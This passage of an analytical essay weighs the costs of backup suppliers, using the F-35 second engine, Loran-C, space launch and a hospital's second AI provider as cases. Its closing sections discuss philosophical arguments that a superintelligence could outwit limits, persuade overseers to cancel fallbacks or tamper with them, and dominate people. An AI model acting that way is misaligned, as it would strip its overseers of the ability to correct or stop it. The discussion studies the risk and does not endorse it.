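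Spending on a safeguard also takes money from something else. For £150,000 the group could hire another radiologist, who would sign about 100 reports each working day. If patients already wait weeks for a report, that radiologist might prevent more delay in an ordinary year than the second provider would in ten.

A safeguard can also add faults of its own. If two AI services are each down 1% of the time and 10% of failures are common to both, both are down at the same time about 0.11% of the time. But if the gateway that switches between them is down 0.5% of the time, the total rises to about 0.6%, most of it caused by the gateway. A second supplier also means a second company that holds patients' data and that hackers could attack.

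### The F-35's second engine

The American military argued for years over whether to pay for a second supplier of engines for the F-35, its newest fighter. Pratt & Whitney made the main engine. In 1996 Congress required the Pentagon to develop an alternative, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed one so that either engine would fit any F-35.

From its 2007 budget onwards, the Pentagon tried to cancel the second engine, while Congress kept paying for it. Auditors and analysts estimated the extra cost of two engines and the savings from competition needed to cover it. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007) presents the estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2007 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation.

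| | Sullivan | Woolsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra development | $1.4 billion | About $2.1 billion |
| Extra cost of buying engines | $2.2–3.1 billion | About $2.1 billion |
| Extra cost of operating and maintaining them | None | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $3.6–4.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Saving needed to break even | 10.3–12.3% over the engine's life | 40% of purchase costs, or 18% if competition also covered support |
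| Savings in earlier engine competitions | About 21% over the engine's life | 11–18% of purchase costs |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third row. Sullivan assumed that two types of engine would cost no more to operate than one, because the number of aircraft and the cost of each flight hour would stay the same. Woolsey and colleagues counted dearer repairs, a second engineering team, a second set of software and a second programme of improvements. Without this row their total would be $4.2 billion, within Sullivan's range even after allowing for inflation. (Sullivan used 2002 dollars, and they used 2006 dollars.)

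They also disagreed about which costs competition could reduce. Sullivan expected savings on both buying and maintaining engines, as in the Air Force's contest between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric in the 1980s. Woolsey and colleagues found no reliable data on competition over maintenance, because the Pentagon had rarely included maintenance in the same contest as the purchase. If competition affected only the purchase price, the second engine would have needed savings more than twice as large as any they had found.

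GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010) raised the estimated extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, but the saving needed to break even hardly changed, at 10.1% to 12.6%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought there would be little real competition, since the Navy and most foreign buyers would each choose one engine and stay with it. An F-35 programme official estimated that paying for the second engine could mean 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years.

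None of these break-even figures included the value of a second engine design as insurance. Each F-35 has only one engine, so if the whole fleet used the same design, a hidden flaw in it could ground every aircraft. The Congressional Research Service concluded that nobody could calculate the probability of this. The Lexington Institute's *Powering JSF* argued that the alternative engine would be less safe, because it would start on a single-engine aircraft, whereas the main engine had matured on a twin-engine one.

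Congress stopped the funding in 2011, and the Pentagon ended the programme on 25 April. Development had been almost 80% complete, according to GE Aerospace's *GE/Rolls-Royce Joint Press Statement* (2011). The Pentagon had projected that supporting a second engine would cost another $2.9 billion, but GAO found that this figure was less precise than a full cost estimate. The two manufacturers continued with their own money until they gave up in December.

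The single engine has had trouble since. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* reported that engine problems kept 9% of F-35s out of action in mid-2020, compared with about 1% or less for other American fighters. In 2024, every engine Pratt & Whitney delivered was late, but the company still earned millions of dollars in incentive fees, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Supporters of the second engine could reasonably cite this record, but it doesn't prove them right. GAO blamed the aircraft's poor availability largely on shortages of spare parts and repair capacity, and a second engine would have needed its own parts and repair workshops.

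A second AI provider should be cheaper to add than a second engine. Most of Sullivan's extra cost came from splitting production, because a factory that makes fewer engines is slower to learn how to make them cheaply. An AI company spreads the cost of its model over many customers, so one hospital's small order hardly matters to it. But the warning about support costs applies to AI, because the hospital has to maintain prompts, connections and tests for both systems as long as it keeps them.

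### Other military purchases

Studies of earlier weapons also disagree about whether a second supplier saves money. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that dual sourcing lost money on all four missile programmes it examined. Letts, McGinn and Beutel (2023), in *Back to the Future*, cite research on 14 missile programmes in which a second supplier cut lifetime costs by 20%. They also report that the reliability of the Navy's Tomahawk missile rose from 80% to 97% after two companies began competing for yearly shares of the order.

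A simple comparison of programmes with one and two suppliers can mislead, because the Pentagon didn't choose at random which programmes got a second supplier. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that it more often added one after the first had shown quality problems. After correcting for this kind of bias, he found significant savings from using two suppliers. His earlier paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), found none for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, the unit cost was lower by the seventh year, but he left open whether the savings would cover the cost of teaching the second company to make it.

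The difference probably depends partly on how much it costs to add the second supplier relative to the size of the order. For Tomahawk, that was less than 2% of the expected production cost. A small clinic might spend more on connecting and testing a second AI than it pays for the first. *Second Sourcing* (Riordan and Sappington, 1989) concluded from a theoretical model that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single source would.

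The way a buyer divides the work also affects the price. Letts and colleagues describe companies that bid high because they realised they would get 40% of an order even if they lost. A hospital that promised its second provider a fixed share of its scans at any price would encourage high bids in the same way.

Second sourcing has also helped companies outside the contract. The American military once made its chip suppliers develop domestic second sources and share technical knowledge with them. Letts and colleagues report that this policy made it easier for new companies to enter the industry in the 1960s and 1970s. The Pentagon still largely abandoned second sourcing when budgets shrank after the Cold War. It continues to pay for more than one supplier in a few fields, such as space launch.

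### Spare capacity in electricity

Power grids keep generators that may run for only a few hours a year. In 2013 the British government used a version of the cost rule to decide how many it needed. It estimated that new generating capacity would cost about £47 a year for each kilowatt, and that customers would lose about £17 for each kilowatt-hour they wanted but couldn't get. An extra kilowatt was therefore worth buying if customers would otherwise go without it for more than about 2.8 hours a year (47 ÷ 17). The government rounded this to three hours, which became the national reliability standard.

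Grid planners can make this calculation because they have decades of records on weather, demand and breakdowns, but even they can misjudge a common-cause failure. In February 2021 extreme cold in Texas froze gas wells, pipelines and power stations at the same time, and much of the capacity counted as reserve wasn't available. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

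Reserves can be expensive. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to pay generators for promising to be available. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next, partly because of expected demand from data centres. PJM pays nearly all its generators this way, so the spare ones account for only part of the bill.

Customers pay for these reserves through their bills. A household could hardly buy a more reliable grid for itself alone, since its neighbours would benefit equally. Ten hospital groups could similarly share one backup AI service for £15,000 a year each instead of £150,000. This would work well if one group's system broke down, but if all ten lost their AI on the same day, a service built for 1,000 scans could handle only half of their 2,000 urgent ones.

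### Who pays to prepare for isolation

CISA's CI Fortify programme asks American operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work for weeks or months without outside suppliers, which has raised the question of who should pay. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said the plan required a great deal of standby equipment and that many companies would not pay for it. James Winebrenner, who runs a network security company, approved of the plan but thought operators had not made the investment needed to carry it out. His company might benefit from such spending, but Forno, an academic, made a similar point.

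The dispute over who should pay for resilience predates CISA's CI Fortify programme. The World Economic Forum (2022) noted that new cyber security laws in Europe and the United States had left operators asking this question, because what society needs from them differs from what their industries need. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and an operator that follows it bears the cost while the hospitals and military bases it supplies share the benefit. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* predicts that state measures, such as New York's water rule of March 2026, will fill some of the gaps in federal funding.

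Operators may find the spending easier to justify if they count ordinary failures as well as war. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA argues that the same preparations help with bad weather and routine breakdowns. If the hospital group also expects a three-day AI outage every second year, the second provider avoids another 600 late scans a year, and the cost per late scan avoided falls from £86 to £64.

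## Keeping the safeguards when one system is clearly better

Each year, the hospital group's board has to reapprove the £150,000 for its second provider. If the main AI keeps improving and never has an outage, the spending will look harder to justify each time. A few ordinary budget decisions can then remove a safeguard that nobody on the board opposed in principle.

### How safeguards wear away

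After five years without needing its backup, the hospital would have spent £750,000 on a system that had never read a scan outside a test. Managers could not tell from the accounts whether the hospital had been lucky or would never need the backup. Cancelling it would save money that year, while any resulting loss might fall on a later manager.

The second provider may also run short of money. Suppose it needs £6 million a year to keep its medical model up to date, and 100 hospital groups each pay it £60,000. If 40 of them leave for a better system, it has to charge the other 60 £100,000 each, and some of those will leave too. It could cut its research instead, but its model would then fall further behind. A hospital that wanted to keep its second provider could therefore lose it because other hospitals had left.

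A safeguard can become inadequate as the main system improves, even if the safeguard itself doesn't change. In the example, each radiologist can check and sign 100 AI reports a day or read 40 scans by hand. Suppose a much better AI lets each of them sign 200, and the group takes on twice as many patients. The table shows how long the group could then read scans by hand before its backlog passed the limit of 3,000.

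| | Current AI | Much better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans arriving per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Scans read per day by hand | 400 | 400 |
| Time to the limit, working by hand | 5 days | Under 2 days |
| Scans finished per day with the local model | 800 | 800 |
| Time to the limit, using the local model | 15 days | 2.5 days |

The radiologists are as quick and the local model as good as before, but the hospital has grown to a size that only the better AI can support. It could have kept its old safety margin by treating the same number of patients, but few hospitals with a waiting list would do that.

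A longer backlog also makes a good second provider more valuable. If its system matched the better AI, it would avoid 46,400 late scans in a 30-day stop instead of 17,400. With one such stop every ten years, each late scan avoided would cost £45 instead of £86, even if the reserved capacity cost twice as much. But if one AI is clearly better than all the others, no second provider can match it.

### A game between two firms

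Competition adds to the pressure. Imagine two companies, A and B, that use AI to read scans for hospitals and compete for the same contracts. Each can keep a fallback or drop it. The table gives each company's yearly result in millions of pounds, compared with what it would earn if both kept their fallbacks. A's result comes first.

| | B keeps its fallback | B drops its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its fallback | 0, 0 | −3, +4 |
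| A drops its fallback | +4, −3 | −2, −2 |

If only A drops its fallback, it saves 2 and uses the saving to cut its price, which wins business worth 3 from B. A can also expect to lose an average of 1 a year to stoppages. A's result is 2 + 3 − 1 = +4, and B's is −3.

If both firms drop their fallbacks, each saves 2 and expects to lose 1, but neither wins business from the other. Each loses another 3 because, when the AI stops, neither firm can read scans or pass urgent ones to its rival. The hospitals then have nowhere to send them, so they cancel contracts or sue. Each firm's result is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2.

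A does better by dropping its fallback, whatever B does. If B keeps its fallback, A gets +4 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. If B drops its fallback, A loses 2 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both drop their fallbacks and end up worse off than if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The two firms' combined payoff is highest, at +1, when exactly one of them has a fallback. In this game, a second fallback costs more than it is worth as long as the first one works. The firms would therefore gain by sharing one, provided that whoever paid for it did not also lose customers.

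The result depends on assumptions that may be wrong. If hospitals were slower to change suppliers, so that the cheaper firm won business worth only 1, the firm that kept its fallback would lose 1 instead of 3. It would lose 2 by dropping the fallback as well, so it would keep it. Hospitals that cared a great deal about reliability might even leave the cheaper firm, but only if they knew which firm had a working fallback, and most customers have no way to find out.

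The expected private loss of 1 is also a guess. If it were above 5, each firm would keep its fallback whatever the other did. Firms that have never had a long stoppage may underestimate the loss, and in the prisoner's dilemma they act on their estimate.

The game also assumes that the firms choose only once. If they chose every year, each could threaten to drop its fallback as soon as the other did. A firm that broke the arrangement would then get 4 in the first year and −2 in every later one, so it would lose overall if it values next year's money at more than two-thirds of this year's. But the threat works only if each firm can check on the other, which is difficult because an untested contract with a second provider looks much like a tested one. With many firms, it would also be harder to see who had broken the arrangement.

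### Navigating by the stars

A safeguard can disappear because a better system exists, even without any competition. The US Naval Academy taught celestial navigation for more than a century. Sailors who learn it can find their position with a sextant, which measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. In the 1990s the Air Force completed GPS, the satellite network that can locate a ship to within feet.

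The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Academy ended its course in 1998 and that the Navy stopped all training in the fleet in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Academy's own account, dates the Academy's removal of the subject to 2006. The Coast Guard Academy also dropped it from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

GPS kept working, but officers grew more worried about jamming, hacking and electrical failure. The Navy brought back celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed classes in 2015. Rogers, an Academy instructor, told Military Times (2015) that the Navy had not taught the subject for about ten years and that new lieutenants lacked the skill.

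The Academy restored only a little of what it had dropped. Its students get three hours on celestial navigation within a broader course. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, noted that the rest of the course covers mainly GPS, radar and other methods, and that students don't learn how to use a sextant in practice. According to Arneson, nearly 600 students a year see more celestial navigation on summer voyages. An officer who has had only the three hours knows how the method works but could hardly be expected to cross an ocean with it.

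The Navy could rebuild the training because older officers remembered the method, a textbook was in its fifteenth edition, and amateur sailors were still buying sextants. Hospitals might not be able to do the same for unaided scan reading. If they all let the skill lapse in the same decade, there would be no amateurs to learn it from.

### Switching off Loran-C

The United States also gave up Loran-C, a radio system that could have backed up GPS. Ships and aircraft worked out their position from the signals of its ground stations, which the Coast Guard ran. Some transmitters had a power of more than a megawatt, so their signals were much harder to jam than the faint ones from satellites. Laboratories also used Loran-C to check their clocks.

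Keeping the stations open cost about $36 million a year, and the government had spent $160 million over ten years on partly modernising them. According to Panbo's *eLoran, dead on arrival?*, an independent team of experts had unanimously recommended completing the upgrade and using the new version, eLoran, as the national backup to GPS for 20 years. President Obama nevertheless declared Loran-C obsolete in May 2009, and Congress agreed in October to let it close.

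Professional Mariner explains that Congress allowed Loran-C to close only if the Coast Guard's commandant certified that closure would not make navigation at sea less safe and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the system as a backup to GPS. Both did so within months, and the Coast Guard began shutting down the stations on 8 February 2010.

The Coast Guard had a fair argument for ending Loran-C. According to MarineLink's *CG to Terminate t Loran-C*, it said that Loran-C was not designed as a full backup for GPS, and that the government could study other backups without keeping the old stations on the air. Critics were defending eLoran, which was unfinished. They also disputed the expected saving of $190 million over five years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2010) called that figure dubious because it left out the cost of demolishing and cleaning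 up the sites.

But Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* noted that the official notice of the closure left open whether GPS needed a backup at all. The Department of Homeland Security had therefore certified that Loran-C was not needed as a backup before the government had decided whether GPS needed one.

Congress returned to the subject in 2014, and in 2018 it passed a law calling for a land-based backup to GPS's time signals. The requirement depended on Congress funding it, and by 2024 there was still no national backup. Britain and other European countries had kept their stations in 2010 as the basis for eLoran, but France and Norway switched theirs off at the end of 2015, and Britain could not run a useful navigation service alone. As in the two-firm game, one country's decision to save money can end a safeguard it shares with its neighbours.

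### Rockets for military satellites

In space launch, the US government kept paying for alternatives after one supplier had pulled far ahead. American law requires the government to keep, as far as practicable, at least two types of rocket able to launch any national security satellite. For years the main supplier was United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and SpaceX, the present leader, was the alternative. SpaceX launched far fewer government missions than ULA until 2016 and overtook it in 2021, according to Defense Daily's *ULA Launch Failure Sets Back U.S. Space Force's Launch Diversity Effort*.

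In April 2025 the Space Force divided its 54 most demanding launches for the next five budget years among three companies. The table shows the division announced in U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025), with a calculated average per launch.

| Company | Expected launches | Expected value | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $212 million |
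| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $341 million |

If SpaceX had flown all 54 missions at its own average price, the total would have been about $2.3 billion lower. This is only a rough estimate of the cost of having three suppliers, because some satellites are harder to launch than others and SpaceX might charge more if it had no rivals. The gap between SpaceX's and ULA's average prices was wider in the first year. SpaceX received seven launches for $845.8 million, or about $121 million each, and ULA received two for $427.6 million, or about $214 million each (Space Systems Command, 2025).

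The yearly assignments have also favoured SpaceX more than the overall plan did. Erwin (2025) reported in *SpaceX lands majority of U.S. national security launches* that SpaceX won five of the next seven launches. That left ULA with four of the first 16. Blue Origin had none, because its New Glenn rocket was not yet certified.

Both alternatives to SpaceX failed in 2026. In February a booster nozzle burned through on ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, for the second time in four flights, and the Space Force stopped using it for military satellites. In May New Glenn exploded on its launch pad. By October the Space Force had moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). ULA will get later launches in exchange, so it keeps its income while SpaceX does the urgent work.

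Vulcan returned on 15 November and failed again, this time losing all 40 Amazon internet satellites on board. New Glenn had not flown since May. Both rockets use Blue Origin's BE-4 engine, and Mediasat's *Amazon Loses 40 Amazon Leo Satellites in Vulcan Centaur Rocket Failure* (2026) reports that investigators traced the May explosion to a valve in one of these engines. Engineers had to refit Vulcan's engines before its November flight. The shared engine is an obvious common-cause risk, but it may not explain the November failure. SlashGear's *Amazon Loses 40 Satellites In Botched Vulcan Rocket Launch* (2026) reports ULA's early findings that the engines worked normally but did not receive enough fuel.

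SpaceX wants to retire its Falcon 9 rocket and move to the much larger Starship, which many military satellites are not designed to fit. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the Space Force recently tried to book three launches and SpaceX declined. No other company offered to take them. SpaceX carried out 85% of American launches in 2025. A senior Space Force official told Politico that he was not worried that any mission would be unable to fly. Musk has tied the retirement to Starship flying reliably several times a week, and government launches could keep Falcon 9 in use into the early 2030s.

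The Space Force still admits new competitors. Two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, joined its list in July 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). But a company must fly successfully before it can bid for a military launch, whereas commercial customers can book rockets that are still in development. Asianet Newsable's *RKLB Stock Edges Up Overnight As SpaceX Passes On 3 Military Missions* quotes a person familiar with the matter who warned that new rockets may be "already sold out" by the time they are proven.

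### A capsule for astronauts

NASA also chose two suppliers to take astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion. Boeing was the established company and received more money, so if NASA had paid for only one capsule, it might well have chosen Boeing's, which has never completed a normal mission with a crew.

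SpaceX's Dragon capsule has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. It docked, but NASA sent it home empty, and its two astronauts waited until the following March to return in a Dragon. Because NASA had two suppliers, SpaceX could rescue Boeing's passengers, but nothing comparable was ready to rescue SpaceX's.

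On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies, and Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon capsule immediately. He took it back within hours. Nobody can tell whether he meant it, and the contracts might have stopped him, but without Dragon, NASA's only way to send people to the space station would have been Russia's Soyuz.

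The price of a seat on Dragon has risen from about $55 million to $78.8 million, according to Ars Technica figures cited in Playtech's *NASA riscă să rămână fără opțiunea care a făcut zborurile cu astronauți*. Inflation explains some of the increase, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the rest came from the lack of a working competitor.

NASA cut its firm orders for Starliner from six flights to four in November 2025 but changed course in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan* (2026), it now intends to buy all six, starting with an uncrewed flight in December 2026 or January 2027, then a crewed one by 2028. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) puts NASA's cost for the repairs and for certifying a new rocket for Starliner at about $359 million. That rocket, Vulcan, failed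 seven weeks after NASA announced the plan.

A dominant supplier may leave because it has found something more profitable to do. A NASA contract saved SpaceX in 2008, when the company had almost run out of money, but SpaceX now has less reason to care whether NASA stays a customer. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned about $2.1 billion from launches, $12.8 billion from its Starlink internet service and $10.9 billion from AI, according to Brumfiel in *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust*. Launches for all customers thus brought in about 8% of the total from these businesses. NASA has booked enough Dragon flights to last through 2028 if they fly every six months, but the International Space Station is due to stay open until 2030.

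### Whether AI has a SpaceX

No AI company has led its field for as long as SpaceX has led in launches. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest of these leads lasted just over three months.

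Some of these changes were between models from the same company. Using Epoch's data, Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one company to another. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of another testing company, Artificial Analysis. When two respected rankings put different models first, the gap between those models is probably small.

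Seven weeks is less than the 60 days the unprepared hospital group needs to change systems. If it switched to the best model, that model would more often than not lose the lead before the radiologists could use it. A hospital with a second provider does not need to switch to each new leader, since either of its systems will be close to the best much of the time.

However, Epoch AI finds that the lead has moved only among American companies since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A hospital outside the United States that always bought the best available AI would have changed suppliers several times and still been exposed to the U.S. government's decisions.

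A short lead could become a lasting one. Training the best models takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it. If AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors, a company that is slightly ahead could use its better system to pull further ahead. Public rankings may also hide an existing lead, because companies keep some of their strongest models for internal research, as the forecasting company FutureSearch points out. And a model can be far ahead in the one task a customer cares about even when average scores are close.

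Customers may also stay with a system after it has lost its lead. Pentagon staff resisted leaving Claude partly because they preferred it, and they had built prompts and workflows around it. A customer can therefore find it hard to leave a supplier even in a market where the top model changes every few weeks.

There are good reasons to expect substitutes in AI, though. A company can release a new model worldwide in a day, openly released models have trailed the leading ones by some months, and several companies have enough money to keep competing. Rockets are harder to replace, because a new one takes years to build and can explode on the pad. In mid-November, two of the three main American launch suppliers could not fly.

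Large customers can also build their own AI tools. Punto Informatico, citing The Information, reports that managers at Meta and Microsoft have told staff to limit their use of Claude, which was costing the companies billions of dollars a year, and turn to the in-house tools MetaCode and Copilot. Price can drive away even satisfied customers, but both companies develop AI themselves, and a hospital could not do the same. An in-house tool may also still use an outside model, as Copilot has used OpenAI's.

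On this evidence, AI has no single leader comparable to SpaceX, so a second provider remains a realistic safeguard. The evidence doesn't show the same for manual work, because each new top model is usually better than the last, which widens the gap between what AI and unaided people can do. The hospital with 2,000 scans a day would have less than two days to restore its service whether it had one excellent AI supplier or six.

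### What has kept redundancy alive

Governments have used legal duties, guaranteed shares, public money and outside tests to stop safeguards from disappearing. Each would change the two-firm game in a different way.

| Device | Effect in the two-firm game | Weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A penalty above 4 makes it pay to keep the fallback | Officials certified that Loran-C was not needed |
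| Guaranteed share for a second supplier | The cheaper firm can't win the 3 from its rival | ULA kept its contracts, but Vulcan was not ready |
| Public funding | Dropping the fallback saves nothing | One budget was enough to end Loran-C |
| Outside testing | Customers and rivals learn who has a working fallback | A government can ignore the result |

The penalty must exceed 4, which is what a firm gains by being the only one to drop its fallback. It must also fall on firms that have a fallback in name only. American nuclear regulators check for this by counting a reactor operator's shifts and testing the operator every year. Congress, by contrast, required only signatures before it let Loran-C close, and the officials who signed belonged to the administration that wanted the closure.

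Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans".

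Neither article would ensure that the hospital could stop using the AI. Article 15 offers backup plans as one method among others, and both articles are about the design of the AI. A hospital could therefore use a compliant system and have no second provider or paper forms, and its radiologists might not have read a scan unaided for years.

A law that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The hospital's scan reader is a medical device, so the later date would probably apply to it.

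A guaranteed share protects the supplier's income, which a legal duty on the customer may not do. In the game, if a firm could not lose business and its rival had dropped its fallback, the firm would get 0 by keeping its own and −2 by dropping it. So at least one fallback would survive. But a supplier keeps its guaranteed share even when it cannot fly, and in 2026 the Space Force needed one that could. The Space Force seems to have recognised the danger of protecting only the same few companies, since it admits new ones every year.

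Public funding works in the game because a firm that pays nothing for its fallback would save nothing by dropping it, so it would have no saving to turn into a lower price and would face only the expected loss of 1. NASA's money has kept Starliner going through failures that would probably have ended a purely commercial project. According to Playtech, NASA has spent about $5.1 billion on Starliner, compared with $3.1 billion to develop and certify Dragon. The weakness of public funding is that it needs a new political decision each year, as it did for the F-35's second engine.

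Testing shows whether the other safeguards work. Starliner's crewed test flight revealed its faulty thrusters while a Dragon was available, and an investigation then produced 61 recommendations. The Space Force's checks kept military satellites off Vulcan before its November failure. Tests are of little use, however, if funders can disregard the results, as they did when experts recommended eLoran.

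The hospital group could combine three of these measures without waiting for a government. It could promise its second supplier 50 scans a day, 5% of the group's work, at a price fixed in advance so that the supplier could not use the guarantee to charge more. The promise would lapse if the supplier's system failed a monthly test on old scans. If ten hospital groups made the same promise, the supplier would have 500 scans a day and a reason to keep its model up to date.

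## Judging whether the safeguards reduce domination

Suppose the hospital group keeps a tested second provider, rehearses its manual procedure and has radiologists who can still read scans unaided. It will lose far less if its AI stops, but other people may still have power over it. Several suppliers acting together might do what none could do alone, and a supplier can harm a customer without cutting off service. The hardest case is an AI far more capable than people, which might dominate them even if it were kind.

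### A kind machine that could do as it liked

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who fear such machines have focused on making them friendly. The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would not be enough, because even a kind owner's pets run free only as long as the owner allows it.

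Sparrow says that on Pettit's theory, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify their actions in terms that people accept, and people must be able to stop them if they don't. Citizens can vote a government out and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If so, an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would listen only for as long as it chose to. An AI that never wanted to harm anybody would not satisfy Sparrow either, because it could still harm people if its wishes changed. He thinks people would remain free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design ruled out any desire to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence and is unsure whether something so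 limited would count as an agent. A fixed design might also contain a mistaken idea of what people want.

He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He assumes for the sake of argument that it might, and admits that he struggles to form his own view.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied in the same journal. He sets out Sparrow's reasoning in steps, which in simplified form are:

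1. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck points out that the steps of Sparrow's argument also apply to God. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of the steps, and Luck suggests giving up the claim that people should want complete freedom. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every rival civilisation. An AI able to act against human wishes would prevent the attack, and Luck thinks this future is clearly better than one in which the AI cannot intervene and the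 attack goes ahead. He proposes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still leaving a good master able to step in for the right reasons.

Luck's example gives a reason to want someone able to stop an atrocity, but whoever has that power can still be subject to control. Police officers can stop a murder and still answer to a court. Luck also says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

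### What the safeguards can weaken

The safeguards weaken the claim that somebody could interfere at will, though mainly for one kind of interference. They do not affect the claim that people should want freedom.

| Way of interfering | What the safeguards do |
|---|---|
| Stopping the service, or threatening to | Reduce the loss, which weakens the threat |
| Giving slanted or wrong answers | Help if staff can still check the answers unaided |
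| Attacking the fallback, for example by altering the paper procedure's source files | Help only if the attacker cannot reach every copy |
| Using force | Nothing |

A system far more capable than people would have every one of these means. It might not need to attack the fallback, since it could use excellent arguments to persuade the hospital's board to cancel it. Paper forms and spare radiologists would not free anyone from domination by the superintelligence that Sparrow imagines.

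Redundancy, manual fallback and human skill could make people less likely to fall under the domination of AI. Bales (2024) explains in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that the fear of AI systems seizing power rests partly on the expectation that people will already have handed them much of it. A society that can do its essential work without AI can more easily refuse a further handover, or reverse one while it still can. The safeguards also work against today's companies and governments, which can cut off a service but are not superintelligent.

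### Leaving one master for another

The political theorist Taylor (2017) argues in *Exit Left* that Pettit and his followers have undervalued the freedom to leave. In Pettit's example, Bob keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard, and Andrea controls him by giving him instructions. Taylor suggests that if many people offered to keep such keys, Andrea could leave anyone who did the job badly and would hardly need to give instructions.

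The possibility of leaving can also make complaints more effective. In 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and many left. Taylor argues that the departures strengthened the protesters who stayed, because the government could keep its remaining citizens only by meeting their demands. He prefers helping people leave to regulating their masters directly, because regulators gain powers they may abuse.

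On his account, exit restrains a powerful party only if the law permits it, people can afford it, and that party loses something when they leave. The hospital group's exit may not meet the last condition, because a company with thousands of customers would hardly notice losing one and might not change its terms to keep it.

Nineteenth-century labour reformers complained that workers who could choose their master still had one, and the same complaint applies to choosing among AI suppliers. Taylor can answer that in a perfectly competitive market nobody is a master, because an employer who underpaid or mistreated workers would immediately lose them. The market for advanced AI is far from this ideal, because there are few suppliers and switching between them takes days or weeks of work.

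Changing suppliers also gives no protection against terms that all suppliers share. Taylor describes hospitals that agree on what to pay nurses, so a nurse who changes hospitals gets much the same wage. If every AI company demanded the right to train its models on patients' scans, a hospital with five suppliers could not escape the demand by switching between them.

Pettit therefore wants people to be able to contest a decision as well as escape it. A hospital's contract might let an independent arbitrator overturn new terms, or a regulator might hear its complaints. Taylor cites Nien-hê Hsieh, who wants something similar for workers, since looking for another job is a burden and they may end up unemployed. The two remedies support each other, because a hospital with no alternative might have to give in before the arbitrator reached a decision, and one with no right to object could only leave.

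### Suppliers that could act together

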